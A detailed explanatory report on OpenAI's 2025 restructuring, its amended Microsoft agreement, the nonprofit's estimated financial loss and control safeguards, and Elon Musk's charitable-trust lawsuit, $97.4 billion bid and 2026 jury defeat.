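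Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel must verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Microsoft can also pursue AGI without OpenAI.

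The new terms lasted six months. When OpenAI announced more funding and new partners, it and Microsoft said jointly that nothing in their agreement had changed. But Windows Central reported that a leaked memo described "frankly staggering" customer demand after OpenAI reached a $50 billion agreement with Amazon in February 2026. On April 27, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract. According to Microsoft, OpenAI can now sell all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

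That last phrase removed AGI from the revenue terms too. Microsoft gained certainty about what it would receive and when, and OpenAI gained customers on other clouds. The charity got nothing comparable for the power its directors had lost. Thompson's home page lists May 1 podcasts about the new deal, but their public titles give only the subject. The amendment does support his January 2025 summary, because by the time of the amendment Microsoft was mostly a large shareholder and one supplier among several.

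### How much the charity gave up

Mowshowitz put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and said it could plausibly exceed $500 billion. He drew on an estimate by the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine that the caps limited investors to about $272 billion in total. If OpenAI eventually pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $728 billion under the caps. With 26 percent it gets $260 billion, which is $468 billion less. If OpenAI pays out only $500 billion, the nonprofit gets $130 billion instead of $228 billion, a loss of $98 billion.

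The loss is therefore largest if OpenAI succeeds on the scale it has promised. A valuation averages over possible futures, and the old claim paid most in the very profitable ones, so even at a $500 billion valuation the loss would be more than $98 billion on Levine's figure. But Mowshowitz thought Levine's figure was too low, and the caps were reportedly due to rise by 20 percent a year. A higher figure and rising caps would both make the nonprofit's old claim smaller. For the loss to exceed $250 billion at the October valuation, the nonprofit would have needed to own more than three-quarters of OpenAI's value. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports a more modest claim from Mowshowitz, that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with over half the shares. That implies a loss of at least $120 billion.

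OpenAI's best reply is that the conversion made the whole company more valuable. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, called the Foundation one of the best-resourced philanthropic organizations ever and announced that it would spend $25 billion on health and on making society resilient to AI. But if the nonprofit's old claim was worth half of OpenAI, the conversion would have had to nearly double the company's value for the new 26 percent stake to be worth as much. California's attorney general accepted the deal relying on OpenAI's representation that it was financially fair to the nonprofit. Outsiders can't check whether it was, because OpenAI has not published the terms of the old caps. On these figures, the nonprofit seems likely to have lost around $100 billion or more, but the loss would reach "hundreds of billions" only if OpenAI became worth much more than it was that October.

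### What the attorneys general won

Mowshowitz was much happier with the control provisions. He called them about as good as one could hope for once OpenAI had decided to become a PBC, and thought they could matter more than the money if they lasted. Whitmer similarly told 80,000 Hours that the outcome was clearly better than the December 2024 plan but "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

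Whitmer defends the safeguards by arguing that people outside OpenAI can enforce them. The attorneys general can now sue over specific promises, whereas before they could rely only on a charity's general duties. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter. The PBC must provide any staff, research or model access the committee needs free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. The PBC also adopted OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. But Not For Private Gain notes that this promise is missing from the certificate of incorporation, where it would bind the PBC.

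He and his co-authors called the end of nonprofit control over AGI a "poignant loss", since OpenAI was founded to keep AGI from a profit-seeking company. They also worried that the warrant rewards the Foundation for rapid growth, which could bias its committee against delaying a release. The mission-only rule does not cover lobbying, for example. Mowshowitz quoted a warning from The Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI could define safety narrowly and treat pricing, partnerships and release dates as ordinary business.

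### Whether control holds when OpenAI needs money

Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did try to when it fired Altman, but employees defeated the attempt. Those employees now hold uncapped shares, so they have at least as much reason to resist another attempt.

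The committee has an easier task than the 2023 board because it can delay one product without removing a popular chief executive, and employees are less likely to threaten to resign over a delay. One of its four members, Adam D'Angelo, voted to fire Altman. But Whitmer pointed out that when the deal closed, all four were part-time directors without a permanent staff of their own, and he wondered whether they would dare to block a product worth billions. Three of them also sat on the PBC's board, where they had to weigh shareholders' interests on most matters.

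Investors' behavior since October 2025 shows that they would accept nonprofit control once the caps were gone. By June 2026 they valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. OpenAI's page on its structure gives the stakes only as of the closing. At the newer valuation, 26 percent would be worth about $222 billion and 27 percent about $230 billion, less any dilution from later funding rounds. The high valuation counts against Thompson's 2023 view that a board with no duty to investors makes a company too risky to back. But Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer, suggested that investors might expect the committee to be toothless, which would explain the valuation just as well.

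OpenAI's plans to go public are the closest thing to a test so far. On the day the restructuring closed, Altman said OpenAI would probably have to list its shares to raise the money it needed. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported the preliminary filing on June 8. Three weeks later, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) noted that OpenAI's losses were widening and that Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue.

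In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing and gave a different reason. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, quoted him as calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, reported that he was referring to OpenAI's work on safety and alignment. If so, OpenAI put off raising money for the sake of its mission. But according to the earlier reports, it also had a commercial reason to wait, and Altman's own decision to delay is weaker evidence of nonprofit control than a delay forced by the Foundation would be.

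A listing would also make it easier for shareholders to enforce the safety terms. Whitmer explained that while OpenAI is private, shareholders must together own at least 2 percent of the PBC to sue its directors on the company's behalf for neglecting the mission. At a valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of stock, whereas $2 million of stock would be enough once OpenAI is public.

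## Musk's lawsuit and his bid for OpenAI

As a donor, Musk tried to hold OpenAI to its founding purpose. He gave the charity about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Some of that money must have arrived after he left the board in 2018, although Thompson wrote that he had stopped paying for OpenAI's operations by then. Fortune (2025) had earlier reported a higher total of about $45 million.

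### The case for Musk

A donor to a charity gets no shares and no return, only the charity's promise to use the money for its stated purpose. OpenAI's founders made that promise publicly more than once. In *Three thoughts on the Musk-OpenAI lawsuit*, Marcus quotes a 2017 video in which Altman said OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Two years later OpenAI took on investors, and by the time of the trial the charity owned only about a quarter of the business.

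Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, trusted neither side and thought Musk's company would benefit if OpenAI lost. He still concluded that "Musk has a point", because OpenAI had used its nonprofit status to recruit people and then abandoned the promise behind it.

Musk also accused OpenAI of breaking a commitment to release its models openly. He called the founders' promises a "founding agreement". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI replied that no formal agreement existed and that it had spent his donation properly. The spending argument is serious because, if OpenAI used the $38 million for research salaries and computing, it did what Musk gave the money for. He needed to show that the charitable purpose also covered what the researchers made with the money, including the technology and the resulting business.

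### OpenAI's reply from the emails

OpenAI responded mostly by citing Musk's emails from 2017 and 2018. In its first court filing, quoted by Fortune (2024), it said he had "supported a for-profit structure for OpenAI, to be controlled by Musk himself", and had walked away when the others refused.

The discussions began after OpenAI's software did well at a 2017 tournament for the video game Dota 2. The Ringer (2026) reported testimony that this success persuaded the founders to keep scaling up. Sutskever told the jury that progress in AI needs a big computer, and that wondering how to get one "was the genesis of the for-profit conversations". In early 2018 Musk proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit company or by merging it into Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board, citing a possible conflict with Tesla's work on AI. Sutskever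 recalled that Musk told him as he left that OpenAI had a zero percent chance of success.

These emails make it hard to believe that Musk gave his money only on condition that OpenAI never became a business. But they don't settle the case, because a charity owes its duties to the public, and a donor's bad motives don't release it from them. The timing is also a problem for OpenAI, because its founders were discussing a for-profit company while it was still accepting Musk's donations.

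### From contract to charitable trust

Musk first sued in a California state court on February 29, 2024, for breach of contract. Within days, under a headline that referred to "OpenAI's Foundational Problem", Thompson wrote that Musk "probably won't win, because there wasn't a contract to be breached", but that the suit did highlight how far OpenAI was from the nonprofit it started as. Others also doubted Musk's chances. The notes for the Sharp Tech episode on the suit link to an article in The Verge that called the case "hilariously bad".

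Musk withdrew the suit and filed a new one in federal court on August 5, 2024, adding racketeering and other federal claims. Most of the added claims were dismissed or dropped, but the charitable trust claim remained. It does not depend on an ordinary contract. If someone gives money intending it to be held for a charitable purpose, and the recipient accepts it on those terms, the recipient must use it for that purpose. Thompson's objection had rested partly on the lack of a contract, and the new claim avoided that part.

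In November 2024 Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block the restructuring until a trial. Fortune (2025) reported that at a hearing in February 2025 she called the dispute "billionaires vs. billionaires" and asked why Musk had put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without a written contract. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the relationship between Musk and Altman had been "built on trust". The judge said that was "just a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake".

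She refused the request in March 2025. According to Courthouse News, she found no contract or gift document setting terms for Musk's donations, only a series of emails, which supports Thompson's premise. But she rejected OpenAI's argument that there was "no evidence" of specific commitments. She called the merits a "toss-up", so the emails could justify a trial but not an emergency order.

The judge declined to block OpenAI's conversion, but parts of her order favored Musk. Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) quotes her as agreeing that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes "significant and irreparable harm". She wrote that the balance of fairness would tip toward Musk if he could prove that a trust existed. She offered to try that claim in the fall of 2025, well before the rest of the case, and Toberoff told Law360 that he intended to accept (*Musk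 Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*).

The trial started in April 2026, six months after OpenAI completed the restructuring. Musk now had to ask the court to undo a finished deal after employees and investors had received new shares, a much bigger request than pausing a plan.

Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial. He still accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and of unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. He accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

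Musk also changed what he was asking for. Public Notice's *Musk aims to kneecap OpenAI with Altman trollsuit* reports that for nearly two years he had wanted $134 billion for himself, about 3,500 times what he gave. The figure was his expert's estimate of how much of OpenAI's value came from his early contributions. Three weeks before the trial, he said the money should go to the charity instead. He also wanted the restructuring unwound and Altman and Brockman removed. OpenAI's lawyers accused him of "sandbagging the defendants" to improve his public image. They may have been right about the motive, but the new request suited the claim much better, because Musk had no obvious right to keep money that belonged to a charitable purpose.

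### The $97.4 billion bid

Musk and several investors offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets in February 2025, while the judge was considering his request to block the restructuring. The bid could cause OpenAI trouble even if it failed.

A charity's directors can sell its assets, but they must get fair value for them. Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have given up control in exchange for shares reportedly worth about $30 billion. OpenAI's own investors and staff were on the other side of that exchange, and without another buyer, outsiders would have had trouble showing that the price was too low.

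Musk's $97.4 billion offer put a public price on the charity's assets. Directors who accepted $30 billion would have had to explain to two attorneys general why the charity should take $67.4 billion less. They could still refuse to sell to Musk, since a charity need not accept the highest bid if it thinks the buyer would damage its mission. But anyone else who wanted control would have had to offer something closer to his price, and the additional shares for the charity would have come out of what investors and employees received.

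It is unclear how much weight the amount of Musk's bid deserved. A rival who expects a refusal can bid high without expecting to pay, and Musk was offering to buy control, which is worth more than a minority stake. OpenAI's lawyers thought the bid proved that he wanted the technology for himself and asked the judge to consider it. She denied the motion as moot after ruling against him. Local News Matters wrote that the offer had probably drawn the attorneys general's attention to the value of the charity's assets.

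In its one-line public summary, Stratechery writes that Musk "messes with OpenAI". That is consistent with an offer that mainly raised the price for other people, but it doesn't establish that Thompson explains the bid this way.

The offer was equal to 62 percent of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation from the previous October, or 32 percent of the $300 billion valuation at which SoftBank invested soon afterward. The Foundation ended up with 26 percent, worth $130 billion, and kept control. Its stake was worth more than Musk offered, though it was a smaller share of the company. The bid can't fully explain the improvement on $30 billion, because Delaware's attorney general had opened a review four months before it. Musk's price became a much poorer guide to what the charity should receive once OpenAI decided in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, because control was no longer for sale.

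The bid came up again at the trial, where it embarrassed Musk's side. His lawyers failed to object to a document during cross-examination, which let in evidence about the offer. The judge stopped the trial to look into the bid's origins, and later criticized Toberoff for "waste of time" testimony on it. Musk's attempt to buy OpenAI seems inconsistent with his argument that a charity must never become a business, though his lawyers could have answered that he had at least offered the charity more than OpenAI's insiders had.

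### The trial and the verdict

Jury selection began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. The nine jurors were advisory, so the judge would make the final decision. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that she refused to let the trial become a debate about the dangers of AI.

Much of the testimony concerned Altman's honesty. Toner and McCauley told the jury about their concerns as directors. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had sown distrust among senior executives, though she had wanted him to remain chief executive. Musk did not come across well either. He admitted that his company xAI had "partly" trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that witnesses had said between 150 and 200 times that they could not recall something, and that nearly all of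 those answers came from Musk's side.

None of this decided the case. According to FindLaw, the time limit for suing is three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk filed in August 2024, so the first claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before August 2021, and the second was too late if he knew before August 2022.

Musk described three phases of growing suspicion and said he concluded only in 2022, when OpenAI was valued at $20 billion, that it was operating as a for-profit business. OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company openly in 2019, but on terms that put the mission first, so a donor could reasonably have thought the charity was still in charge. OpenAI presented evidence that Musk knew of the change by 2021. The Ringer's Katie Baker, who attended the first and last weeks, wrote that his old tweets and emails suggested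 he had felt betrayed for years before the cutoffs.

On May 18 the jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had filed both claims too late. They never got past the first question on the verdict form, as the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explained. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the judge adopted their finding as the court's own and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the charitable trust claim.

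Thompson therefore predicted the winner correctly, but the jury neither adopted nor rejected his reason. The March 2025 order came closest to testing it, because the judge agreed that there was no written contract but still thought Musk might win. Thompson's other observation, that OpenAI had moved far from its origins, did not depend on the verdict. OpenAI's main defense on timing was that Musk should have noticed that change sooner.

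### The appeal

The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. His chances looked poor because when he knew about the change is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury on the facts. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, and *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported her saying that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

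The dismissal still stood in late November 2026. On November 26 the Chinese news site Ifeng, citing Reuters, described the May defeat without mentioning an appeal. The article was about the next trial between the two sides, due to begin in Fort Worth, Texas, in March 2027. In that case Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolize the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September. The antitrust case will not decide what OpenAI owes its charity.

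### Sharp's view that the suit had already succeeded

Three days before the verdict, Andrew Sharp published an essay in Sharp Text titled *Elon's OpenAI Lawsuit Is Boring and Insulting, and It's Already a Success*. Reece, a blogger who recommended the essay, quotes its judgment that "Musk is wrong here and he should lose." Sharp's reason was that Musk was "the most dishonest character in that courtroom" on the facts in dispute, even though his lawyers had spent every day of the trial on Altman's dishonesty.

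Thompson focused that week on Musk's business. *xAI*, his index of pieces on the company, summarizes a May 12 Update on xAI's deal to lease a data center to Anthropic. He found the deal "shocking but not surprising" and advised Musk to do more to serve other companies.

Whether the suit succeeded depends on what Musk wanted from it. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune had long assumed that Musk's aim was the lawsuit itself, whatever the result, and had expected him to settle at the last minute. Musk did approach OpenAI's founders two days before the trial. When Brockman rebuffed him, Musk replied that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America".

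By that standard, Musk got some of what he wanted. Former colleagues questioned Altman's truthfulness under oath, the public read Brockman's private diary, and Republican politicians began asking about Altman's possible conflicts of interest. But the trial also damaged Musk, whom Baker thought its most unpleasant witness, and it did not change how OpenAI is run. Altman and Brockman kept their jobs, the restructuring stood, and OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing three weeks after the verdict.

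### What nobody has decided about the charity's assets

No court has ruled on whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves at the charity's expense. The judge's most recent comment on the merits described them as a "toss-up".

The jury's finding about what Musk knew years earlier also doesn't show whether the charity got a fair price in October 2025. The Ringer reported from the trial that the University of Michigan's endowment had put $20 million into OpenAI early on, and that the stake was now worth $2 billion. That is a hundredfold gain, exactly the cap OpenAI set for its first investors. If Michigan invested on those terms, any further profit would have gone to the nonprofit under the old structure, but Michigan now keeps it.

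Musk lost because the jury thought OpenAI had changed in plain view. He complained that the judge had given out a "free license to loot charities if you can keep the looting quiet", but secrecy would have helped him, because the time limit for suing ran from when he knew or should have known what OpenAI was doing. The better complaint is about who gets to sue. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. Few donors could afford a suit like this one, and Musk, who could, was running a competitor.

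The verdict does not bind the attorneys general. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025 and accepted the restructuring six months later. No court has examined whether the terms of the restructuring were fair to the charity.
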